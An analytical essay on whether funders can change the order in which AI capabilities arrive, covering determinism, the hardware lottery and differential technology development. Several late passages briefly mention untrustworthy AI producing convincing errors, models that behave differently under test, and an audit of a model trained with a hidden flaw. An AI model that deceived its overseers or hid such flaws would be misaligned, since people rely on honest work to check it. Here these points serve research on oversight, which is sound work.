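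Their next argument is that isolated societies converge. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had independently developed irrigation, currency, a concept of zero and cities on a grid. Drago replies that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable animals, but he points out that people can push carts, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs instead of using carts. Either way, the comparison is between what two societies had after more than ten thousand years apart. They could have reached the same technologies in a different order, and a five-year gap between two AI capabilities would be too short to show up on that scale.

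Competition is a better argument for determinism on a timescale of a few years. Barnett and colleagues say that societies could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas were good substitutes, and human cloning because it would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They argue that restrictions failed where the advantage was large and immediate. For example, US attempts to control strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years.

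However, steering doesn't require preventing a technology permanently, and they accept that delay may be possible. Delaying one capability by two years relative to another would change the lead time, even if developers eventually built both.

Drago objects that the argument is unfalsifiable, because its supporters can say that any technology people held back must not have offered a decisive advantage. This is a fair complaint about examples chosen in hindsight. Barnett and colleagues could answer it by naming now the AI capabilities that would offer a decisive advantage, and predicting that those will arrive first whatever governments and funders do.

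Drago's main counterexample is renewable energy, which governments subsidised for years before it could compete with fossil fuels. It shows that public money can make a technology develop sooner. But energy sources are substitutes for one another, and Barnett and colleagues already accept that societies can choose among substitutes. The two sides may disagree less about the past than about whether AI that assists people is a good enough substitute for AI that replaces them.

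*human agency at stake*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that automation is inevitable but denies that this is what limits human agency. It responds to another writer, who argues that technological paths diverge and that history follows a power law. If history does follow a power law, some people's decisions may matter far more than others'. This seems plausible for AI, where a few companies train the most advanced models. A few executives could change the order in which capabilities arrive even if the market stayed the same, though that would be little help to a funder they ignore.

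### The hardware lottery

A research idea can also win because it suits existing hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker (2020) calls this the "hardware lottery".

Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but training a network requires multiplying large grids of numbers, which the standard processors of the time did badly. Graphics processors, or GPUs, do many simple calculations at once. Companies had developed them for video games and animation, and in the 2000s researchers began using them to train neural networks. In 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same job with two ordinary cores and four GPUs.

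Software had a similar effect. Until the mid-1990s, AI researchers mostly used the programming languages LISP and Prolog, which suited systems built from logical rules but made neural networks awkward to write. Hooker thinks rule-based AI stayed popular for so long partly because it suited these languages.

This history counts against strict determinism, because demand for computer games affected when neural networks became practical. Without the games industry, suitable chips might have come years later. Companies tried to build specialised computers in the 1980s and 1990s, but most of these projects failed for lack of customers. A determinist could reply that somebody would have built suitable chips eventually, and Hooker acknowledges how hard it is to know what would have happened with different hardware.

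Once an industry has settled on its hardware, changing direction is expensive. According to Hooker, a new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years to develop, and it makes financial sense only if its intended use will last more than three years. Manufacturers therefore design for methods that are already popular. She describes how capsule networks, an unusual computer vision design, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about text diffusion, which refines a whole passage over several steps instead of adding one token at a time. Text diffusion could lose out to the transformer, the design behind most current language models, because chip makers now optimise for transformers.

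Researchers also have some influence over which hardware gets made. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for new kinds of hardware before that hardware is widely available, which would also give manufacturers a reason to make it.

Hardware mostly favours particular methods, though, rather than particular subjects. A transformer trained on chemistry runs on the same chips as one trained on contract law. The hardware lottery may help explain why large neural networks came to dominate AI, but it can't explain why their developers would work on coding before biology. Demand and data are more likely explanations for that.

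### How the budgets compare

Commercial budgets are now far larger than what a public or charitable funder is likely to spend on one capability. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Developers' income has grown too. Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $65 billion by the end of July, according to *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026).

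Grants to develop chosen capabilities are usually in the millions of dollars. The AI for Math Fund, run by Renaissance Philanthropy, awarded about $18 million in its first round in 2025 for projects such as mathematical datasets and software. The four companies would spend that much in 13 minutes at their planned rate of capital spending.

That comparison understates the funder's influence. Most of the $725 billion buys buildings and chips that can be used for any subject, and much of the capacity goes to cloud computing for other companies. The funder needs to know how much developers spend on the capability it wants to advance. A $10 million grant adds 1% if they already spend $1 billion a year on it, but multiplies the total by six if they spend $2 million. Developers rarely publish these figures, so a funder often has to guess.

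Timing also matters, because donors who want to influence the most advanced models now have to compete with much higher salaries than in 2015. Drago writes that OpenAI began as a nonprofit that year with a billion-dollar donation from people who expected no return. The billion was a pledge, and OpenAI later said it had received about $130 million in donations, but even that was a lot of money for AI research at the time. By 2025, according to Drago, Meta had offered a single researcher $1 billion and then reportedly raised the offer to $1.5 billion.

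Drago says that the donation, Google's decision to publish its work on the transformer, and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT together brought general intelligence decades closer. That is hard to support, because other laboratories were working on language models and might have released something similar a few years later. It is much easier to defend the claim that early donations helped create a company that now influences the whole field.

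### What a small funder can supply

A funder with a small budget has the best chance of influencing AI progress by providing something that developers would use but have no reason to pay for themselves. Suppose a dataset costs $10 million to make, and ten developers would each earn an extra $2 million from it. No developer would pay for it alone, although together they would gain $20 million. A funder who makes the dataset and gives it away can improve all ten models without persuading any company to change its plans.

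The Protein Data Bank is the best-known example in science. Researchers have deposited protein structures in this public archive since 1971, and DeepMind used it to train AlphaFold. Governments had paid billions for the experiments behind the archive, which itself cost little by comparison. A small funder may therefore achieve more by organising existing data than by trying to produce new data.

A new dataset also has to teach something that models wouldn't soon learn anyway. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that a dataset of logic puzzles is more likely to bring a capability forward than one of mathematics problems, because training on other subjects helps less with logic puzzles than with mathematics. The effect could still be short-lived if developers were about to buy similar data, and their heavy spending on training environments suggests they often are.

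A benchmark can be cheaper still. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that an academic group released in 2009, gave researchers a public way to compare vision systems, and many of them concluded from the 2012 results that neural networks worked. Benchmarks can also attract effort through prestige. Hooker notes that companies sponsored specialised chess computers for the publicity of beating a human champion, at a time when most specialised hardware made no commercial sense. A good test of a neglected skill might attract developers in the same way. But it can't create lasting demand for the skill, and developers may improve their systems' scores without making the systems much more useful.

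A guaranteed buyer creates demand directly. Suppose a tool would cost $50 million to develop, has a 50% chance of working, and would then bring in $20 million. The developer's expected revenue is $10 million, so it won't start. If a funder promises to buy another $80 million of the finished tool, expected revenue rises to $50 million and the developer breaks even. A $40 million grant would have the same expected cost, but the funder would lose that money if the project failed. With the promise, the funder pays only if the tool works. However, it has to define "works" in advance, and the developer has to raise the $50 million upfront.

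Such a promise would give the largest developers little incentive. Even if the tool succeeded, $80 million would be about 0.1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, and the company could probably earn more by assigning the same researchers to other work. A small specialised company has fewer alternatives, so it would be more likely to accept.

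## Whether the order of arrival can be changed

A funder who gets a protective tool built sooner has steered AI progress only if the danger it guards against doesn't arrive sooner by the same amount. The policy of trying to speed up protective tools relative to dangers is called differential development, and it is older than current AI.

### Where the idea comes from

The Mohists, a philosophical school in ancient China, tried to talk rulers out of attacking other states and taught threatened cities how to defend themselves. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg suggests this may be the earliest attempt to reduce the harm from some technologies by spreading others.

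The modern argument for changing the order in which technologies arrive comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he argued that nobody could reliably ban a technology with large commercial potential, but that people could still influence how fast different technologies developed, and perhaps their order. He recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. For biological weapons, this meant promoting vaccines, drugs and sensors while delaying the weapons.

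Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into advice for governments and funders. They recommend advancing safety technologies, defensive technologies and substitutes. Sandberg's examples are, respectively, carbon capture, which makes a coal plant less harmful; seat belts, which protect people without changing the engine; and solar power, which replaces coal. The policy works only if someone can predict a technology's effects and change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are "sometimes viable", and the peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), reaches the same conclusion.

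Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, added a political concern in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. According to Fist and colleagues, he worries that a heavy-handed response to a danger could itself be disastrous, so he wants a broad research programme on defensive technologies that avoids centralised control. Supporters call this defensive acceleration, or def/acc.

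Two essays from 2025 apply these ideas to AI, with somewhat different aims. Forethought wants to speed up AI applications that reduce existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). Fist and colleagues, at the Institute for Progress, think focusing on risk neglects the benefits of progress. They cite an estimate that a set of achievable medical technologies, including better vaccines for malaria and tuberculosis, would save about 3.6 million lives a year.

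### The argument in four steps

The case for differential development rests on four premises:

1. The order in which capabilities arrive affects how much good or harm they do.
2. That order isn't already fixed.
3. Someone can tell helpful capabilities from harmful ones early enough to act.
4. An intervention can bring the helpful capability forward by more than the harmful one.

If each of the four premises independently had an 80% chance of being true for some project, all four would hold only 41% of the time. Those odds might still justify a cheap project with a large potential benefit, but they are a reason to check each premise for the particular project instead of relying on the idea's general appeal.

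### Does the order matter?

Sandberg sees no strong reason why people had to begin long sea voyages before they invented vaccines. He argues that if vaccines had come first, they would have prevented the pandemics that European ships brought to the Americas. Nobody can test this, but a vaccine is more useful before an epidemic than after it.

Fist and colleagues think the order matters especially for AI because many of its capabilities have both offensive and defensive uses. AI could help design a virus or detect one in sewage, and whichever comes first could determine whether an outbreak spreads. They also argue that AI progress is sensitive to its starting conditions. It is fast where data is plentiful and real-world obstacles are few, so a policy that supplies data or removes an obstacle could change which use comes first.

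Even if people eventually build everything, the order in which they build it can affect the dangers they face on the way. Bostrom's technology completion conjecture, which could be raised as an objection to steering, is that humanity will obtain every important capability that is possible unless research stops. But the conjecture only covers what people will have in the end. The essay *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* uses a model in which humanity would be safe if it discovered every technology at once, and only certain orders of discovery are dangerous.

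A more practical worry is that a lead of a few months in developing a defence is worth little if the people it should protect take years to adopt it. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with electronic locks to prevent unauthorised use. According to Sandberg, military resentment delayed the locks for years, and some officers may have deliberately set the codes to a row of zeros.

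### Four ways to speed up an application

Forethought describes four ways to make an AI application arrive sooner. One is to provide training data and methods for marking a system's answers. To build AI that helps officials avoid serious mistakes, for example, someone could collect records of past mistakes. To automate a field of research, scientists could save and share their working notes and conversations. A good test also helps, because a system can practise against it automatically and developers may compete for the best score. Forethought notes that, ideally, training towards the test would bring little improvement on other tasks.

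Another way to change the order is scaffolding, the software around a model that divides up a job, supplies tools or checks the results. It can improve performance on one task without retraining the model. The next model may make the scaffolding unnecessary, but Forethought thinks building it could still be worthwhile if it helps during a critical period or produces useful training data.

As AI does more of the research, companies should be better able to steer it by allocating compute. A company may have to hire or retrain people to change what its human researchers study, but it could give automated researchers different work. Anyone who can persuade the company's leaders would then have more influence over which applications advance.

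The last way to change the order is to remove barriers that have little to do with AI. An application may go unused because its interface is poor, it lacks good privacy protection, or institutions don't trust it. Fist and colleagues give the example of using AI to rewrite the software that runs critical infrastructure. Slow government purchasing would delay this, and officials could start fixing that before the models are ready.

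Forethought leaves learning algorithms and most model designs out of its proposal because improvements to them usually help too many applications at once. It therefore accepts part of the single-ability view by treating some sources of AI progress as impossible to aim at one application.

Forethought thinks the possible speed-up might be only weeks or a few months for applications that are obviously profitable or already fashionable. It could be many months or even years where incentives are weaker or the application is harder to imagine. Forethought finds it hard to imagine a speed-up of decades. These estimates are judgements, and a careful reader could reasonably halve or double them.

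Companies already pay for cyber defence, so a funder could probably bring it forward by only a relatively short time. Few customers want software for verifying arms treaties, so a funder might bring that forward by much more. But weak demand could also mean nobody uses the software when it arrives.

### When a speed-up reverses the order

Suppose an AI tool that exploits software weaknesses is due in month 12, and a tool that repairs them is due in month 14. Attackers would have a two-month lead. If a funder brings the repair tool forward by three months and nothing else changes, it arrives in month 11, and defenders have a one-month lead.

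Three months can be a long time in AI. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, in three months it grows by a factor of

$$2^{3/4} \approx 1.7$$

so a system that could handle ten-hour tasks would be able to handle 17-hour ones. At METR's faster estimate for software, one doubling every 89 days, the factor would be about 2.

The same work may also help attackers, however. Let $s$ be the speed-up of the defence, $g$ the attackers' original lead, and $k$ the share of the speed-up that spills over to the attack tool. The defenders' lead is then

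$$L = s(1-k) - g$$

With a three-month speed-up and a two-month gap, this is $1 - 3k$ months.

| Share that spills over | Attack tool arrives | Defence arrives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 12 | Month 11 | Defenders lead by 1 month |
| One third | Month 11 | Month 11 | Both arrive together |
| Two thirds | Month 10 | Month 11 | Attackers lead by 1 month |
| All | Month 9 | Month 11 | Attackers lead by 2 months |

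The defenders' lead disappears once a third of the speed-up spills over. The funder still gains beyond that point, because a one-month lead for attackers is better than a two-month lead. The relative gain disappears only when all of the speed-up spills over, in which case the funder has brought both tools forward by three months without improving the defenders' position relative to attackers.

Even a smaller spillover makes the attack tool arrive earlier, which the gap doesn't measure. With a spillover of one third, the tool arrives in month 11 instead of month 12, so a hospital has one month less for its other preparations, such as replacing old computers or training staff.

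It is hard to know how large the spillover would be. The transfer experiments described earlier measured points on tests, not months of progress, and their results varied widely. Agents trained in one simulated environment improved on average less than a tenth as much in the others as in the one they trained in. If spillover in months were that small, defenders would keep most of their lead. But finding flaws to repair them and finding flaws to exploit them are much more alike than online shopping and household tasks are, so a spillover of more than a third seems quite possible.

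The dates in the example are also far more precise than any real forecast. Suppose the gap between the two arrival dates is normally distributed, with a mean of two months in the attackers' favour and a standard deviation of three months. Without the funder, the defence has about a 25% chance of arriving first. A three-month speed-up with no spillover raises this to 63%. If the standard deviation is 12 months, the same speed-up raises the chance only from 43% to 53%. When forecasts are poor, a funder can improve the odds but can't expect to determine the order.

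Installation adds another delay. If attackers can use their tool immediately but defenders need two months to test and install repairs, a defence that arrives in month 11 doesn't protect anyone until month 13. The funder would then need to speed up the defence by more than four months or make installation faster.

### Spillover into general AI progress

A protective application might also speed up AI progress as a whole. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) accepts this but argues that the effect would often be small. A negotiation tool, for example, is peripheral to the main work of improving AI. It might speed up progress by attracting investment to the field, or slow it down by drawing talented people away from other AI work.

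Tools that automate research are more likely to affect general progress. For these tools, Forethought recommends comparing the benefit of having the tool early with the value of the preparation time society loses. In an invented example, a tool lowers the chance of a disaster by one percentage point, but each month by which it speeds up general progress raises that chance by 0.2 points. The tool is then worth building if the speedup is less than five months. People who disagree about the danger of faster progress would use very different numbers.

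Forethought is right that some application could be useful enough to justify faster progress, however bad someone thinks that is. But this doesn't help a funder identify the application.

### Shared bottlenecks in alignment research

The conflict is sharpest in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Forethought hopes that automating this research early enough would let safety techniques keep up with more powerful systems. But the weaknesses that hold current AI back in ordinary AI research, such as poor judgement on messy problems with no answer to check against, may also hold it back in alignment research. A model that improved on such problems would probably improve at both kinds of research.

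Improvements that seem narrow can turn out to be general. Researchers found that asking a language model to "think step by step" made it better at some reasoning problems. Developers later built on this idea in reasoning models, which are better at many kinds of task. A technique that helped a model think about a philosophical problem in alignment could also make models better at other tasks.

Supporters sometimes reply that developers already spend so much on capabilities that a small outside group couldn't speed them up. But they also say that the group could make real progress on skills that alignment research needs. If those skills are useful for AI research generally, the two claims are hard to reconcile.

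More plausibly, the two kinds of research need the same skills in different proportions. If alignment research depends mostly on conceptual reasoning, and capability research mostly on writing code and running experiments, better conceptual reasoning would speed up alignment research more than capability research. In the formula above, $k$ would be below 1 but might still be too high to reverse the order.

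People would also need good reason to believe an AI was working honestly before they could hand alignment research over to it. A more capable but untrustworthy AI could produce convincing mistakes faster than people could find them. A funder may therefore do more good by paying for direct work on alignment, such as ways to detect when a model behaves differently during a test, than by making models better at research.

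Restricting automated AI research would avoid some of this overlap. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes allowing only an international project to train very large models intended to automate AI research or produce other catastrophic technologies. Companies could still train large models for other purposes, and governments would subsidise helpful ones, such as models for forecasting or policy advice. Forethought admits that outsiders might be able to fine-tune a permitted model into a prohibited one. The permitted skills are also broad, so a model that gives excellent advice on any policy would probably be quite good at planning AI research too.

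### When a general model makes the tool redundant

A protective tool may also have a short useful life. A general model can overtake a specialised one, as GPT-4 overtook BloombergGPT on several financial tests. Forethought gives the example of earlier translation software, which deep learning made obsolete. A funder might also pay for work that a company was about to do. The company could then do something else, and the tool would arrive hardly any sooner. Or automation might soon make the work so cheap that there was no point in doing it early.

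These problems are less serious if the tool's results last after the tool is obsolete. Suppose a specialized repair tool arrives in month 11, and in month 14 a general model can do everything it does. The tool was useful for only three months, but any weakness defenders repaired in that time stays repaired. A forecasting tool that was three months ahead of a general model would have less lasting effect, unless it had influenced an important decision.

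An early push can also lead to further progress. According to Sandberg, the price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time the total number shipped has doubled. After ten doublings, the price is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, of what it was at the start. Early buyers therefore made panels cheaper for later buyers. An AI tool could have a similar effect if using it produced data that improved the next version, but not if a better general model replaced it.

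Forethought recommends choosing work that is less likely to become redundant. A high-quality dataset can be useful for several generations of models, while scaffolding written for one model may be useless with the next. Work that depends on people or on biological experiments is also harder for automation to overtake. For example, cheaper AI researchers wouldn't shorten an experiment that takes six months because cells have to grow.

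Sometimes it is better to wait for AI to improve. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification. Fist and colleagues think that verifying the software behind all critical infrastructure this way would be extremely expensive today but could suddenly become affordable as AI gets better at long programming tasks. They suggest tracking the relevant abilities and preparing for rapid deployment instead of paying for all the work now.

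### Telling protective tools from dangerous ones

People often disagree about which technologies are protective. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) gives the example of a missile shield, which seems purely defensive but might make a country more willing to attack first because it no longer fears retaliation. Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with advanced AI, or might give companies and governments more control over people. Nielsen thinks vaccines are clearly protective overall, but even they could help an army use a disease as a weapon if it vaccinated its own side first.

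Opinions about which technologies to promote can change. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, among the technologies especially worth promoting. He recognised its dangers but thought that getting it early would reduce other risks, such as those from self-replicating machines. He also listed surveillance as a technology that could reduce risk. Nielsen suspects that few people would now describe work on superintelligence as differential development, and he expects surveillance to increase risk by default.

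Sandberg describes a case where even military censors misjudged a technology. In the 1960s Pyotr Ufimtsev, a Soviet scientist, worked on surfaces that don't reflect radar. The authorities saw no military value in the work and let him publish it, and American engineers later used a translation of his book in developing a stealth bomber.

Sandberg thinks such judgements are easier when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly enough for people to observe its effects. Encryption that can withstand quantum computers is a clear example of a protective technology. General-purpose technologies are harder to judge because they have many unpredictable uses. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to steer general AI models, but less of a problem for someone building a narrow system to screen DNA orders for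 dangerous sequences.

Another approach is to look for tools that are hard to use for attack. *Beyond Defensive Technology* discusses whether a technology could work only when people are using it for defence. This would be difficult in cybersecurity, because attackers can study a published repair to learn what weakness it fixes, then target anyone who hasn't installed it.

The better strategy may also differ between fields. Fist and colleagues think speeding up defence may be enough in cybersecurity, where defenders can quickly deploy the same kind of AI that attackers use. Parts of biology seem to favour attackers, because a virus can spread faster than governments can install air disinfection or distribute vaccines. Fist and colleagues would also restrict access to dangerous capabilities there, for example by requiring companies that make DNA to check their customers and orders.

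### Speeding up, slowing down or changing the design

Forethought prefers speeding up protective applications to slowing down dangerous ones, partly because one actor can speed up an application alone. Most people are also willing to support a useful application, while delaying a technology usually creates opponents.

A simple calculation shows why being able to act alone matters. Suppose each of 20 laboratories has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous technology is safe to build. The chance that at least one builds it is

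$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$$

If 20 funders each have a 10% chance of backing a valuable protective tool, there is likewise an 88% chance that at least one will. Sandberg therefore thinks protective technologies benefit from needing only one willing actor, just as dangerous ones are hard to stop for the same reason. But he assumes the tool really is protective. One mistaken funder is enough to get a dangerous tool built if it looks protective.

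Slowing a technology down can still be useful. Nielsen compares an imperfect ban to a lock on a house, which won't stop a determined burglar but is still worth having. In 1960 John F. Kennedy warned that 10, 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1964. According to Fist and colleagues, only two more countries developed them in that time, and four more have done so since. They credit this slow spread to decades of effort to contain the technology. Nuclear weapons may also have spread slowly because they need rare materials and large, visible facilities. Training the most advanced AI needs large facilities too, but copying a finished model does not.

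Another option is to change the type of AI that developers build, which Forethought calls differential paradigm development. Developers can build an agent by putting scaffolding around a language model, so that it writes out its plans and passes them from step to step, or by training the whole agent only on whether it succeeds. People can read at least some of what the scaffolded agent is doing, so a funder concerned about safety might want that design to become standard.

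Success could have lasting effects, because later developers build on existing tools and methods. Forethought suggests showing what the safer design can do, creating tests that reward qualities such as honesty, and subsidising the design or taxing its rivals. But it acknowledges that one design may be bound to win, that wealthy companies often choose the dominant design, and that supporting a new one could speed up AI in general. An outside funder would probably have the best chance with a promising design that nobody has tested properly.

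This would not necessarily change the order in which capabilities arrive. If both kinds of agent could do the same things by the same date, the benefit would be that people could understand and control one of them better.

### What programmes have produced so far

The best-known programme of this kind is the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Seven finalist teams built systems to find and repair weaknesses in open-source software without human help. DARPA reports that in the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 weaknesses that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 weaknesses that the organisers hadn't planted.

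These are useful outputs, but they don't show that the order of capabilities changed. The teams relied largely on commercial language models, whose developers were improving them anyway, and companies had their own reasons to build similar tools. How much DARPA gained depends on how much later those tools would have appeared without the competition, whether a month or two years. The systems also found more of the planted weaknesses than they repaired, and attackers can use the ability to find weaknesses too.

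Google's Big Sleep comes closer to an example of defenders getting ahead. Fist and colleagues report that it found a weakness in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers had known about and were about to exploit. The discovery allowed a repair in time. This is good evidence that AI can help defenders fix a particular weakness before attackers exploit it. But the attackers had still found this one first, and a single success isn't enough to show whether defensive AI in general is arriving sooner relative to offensive AI.

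Developers can also give defenders access to a new model before they release it to everyone. Suppose a model that is good at both attack and defence is ready in month 12, security teams get it immediately, and the public gets it in month 14. Defenders gain two months even though both capabilities arrived on the same day. This restricts access rather than steering progress, but it may achieve much of what steering is meant to. A good measure of whether such a scheme works would be how many more serious weaknesses the participating companies repaired before the public release than they would have without the model. The number of companies taking part is a much weaker measure.

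A stronger test would randomise the order in which software projects receive a repair tool. If the projects that received it earlier fixed their weaknesses sooner and suffered fewer successful attacks, that would be good evidence that the tool protected them. To estimate the effect on lead time, researchers would also need to know whether the programme had helped attackers, for example by publishing code they could adapt.

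Automated alignment research has also produced some measured results. In July 2025 Anthropic reported on an AI agent that investigated a model researchers had trained to have a hidden flaw. The agent identified the cause in 13% of attempts. When another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations, the success rate rose to 42%. This shows that AI can do part of a safety researcher's job under test conditions.

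It doesn't show that safety research is gaining on capability research, because the same models also help developers write code and run experiments. A developer could investigate this by giving some researchers in both fields a new AI tool and measuring how much faster they finished comparable projects than colleagues without it. If safety projects took 30% less time and capability projects 10% less, the tool would favour safety, but the reverse result would mean that it put safety research further behind.
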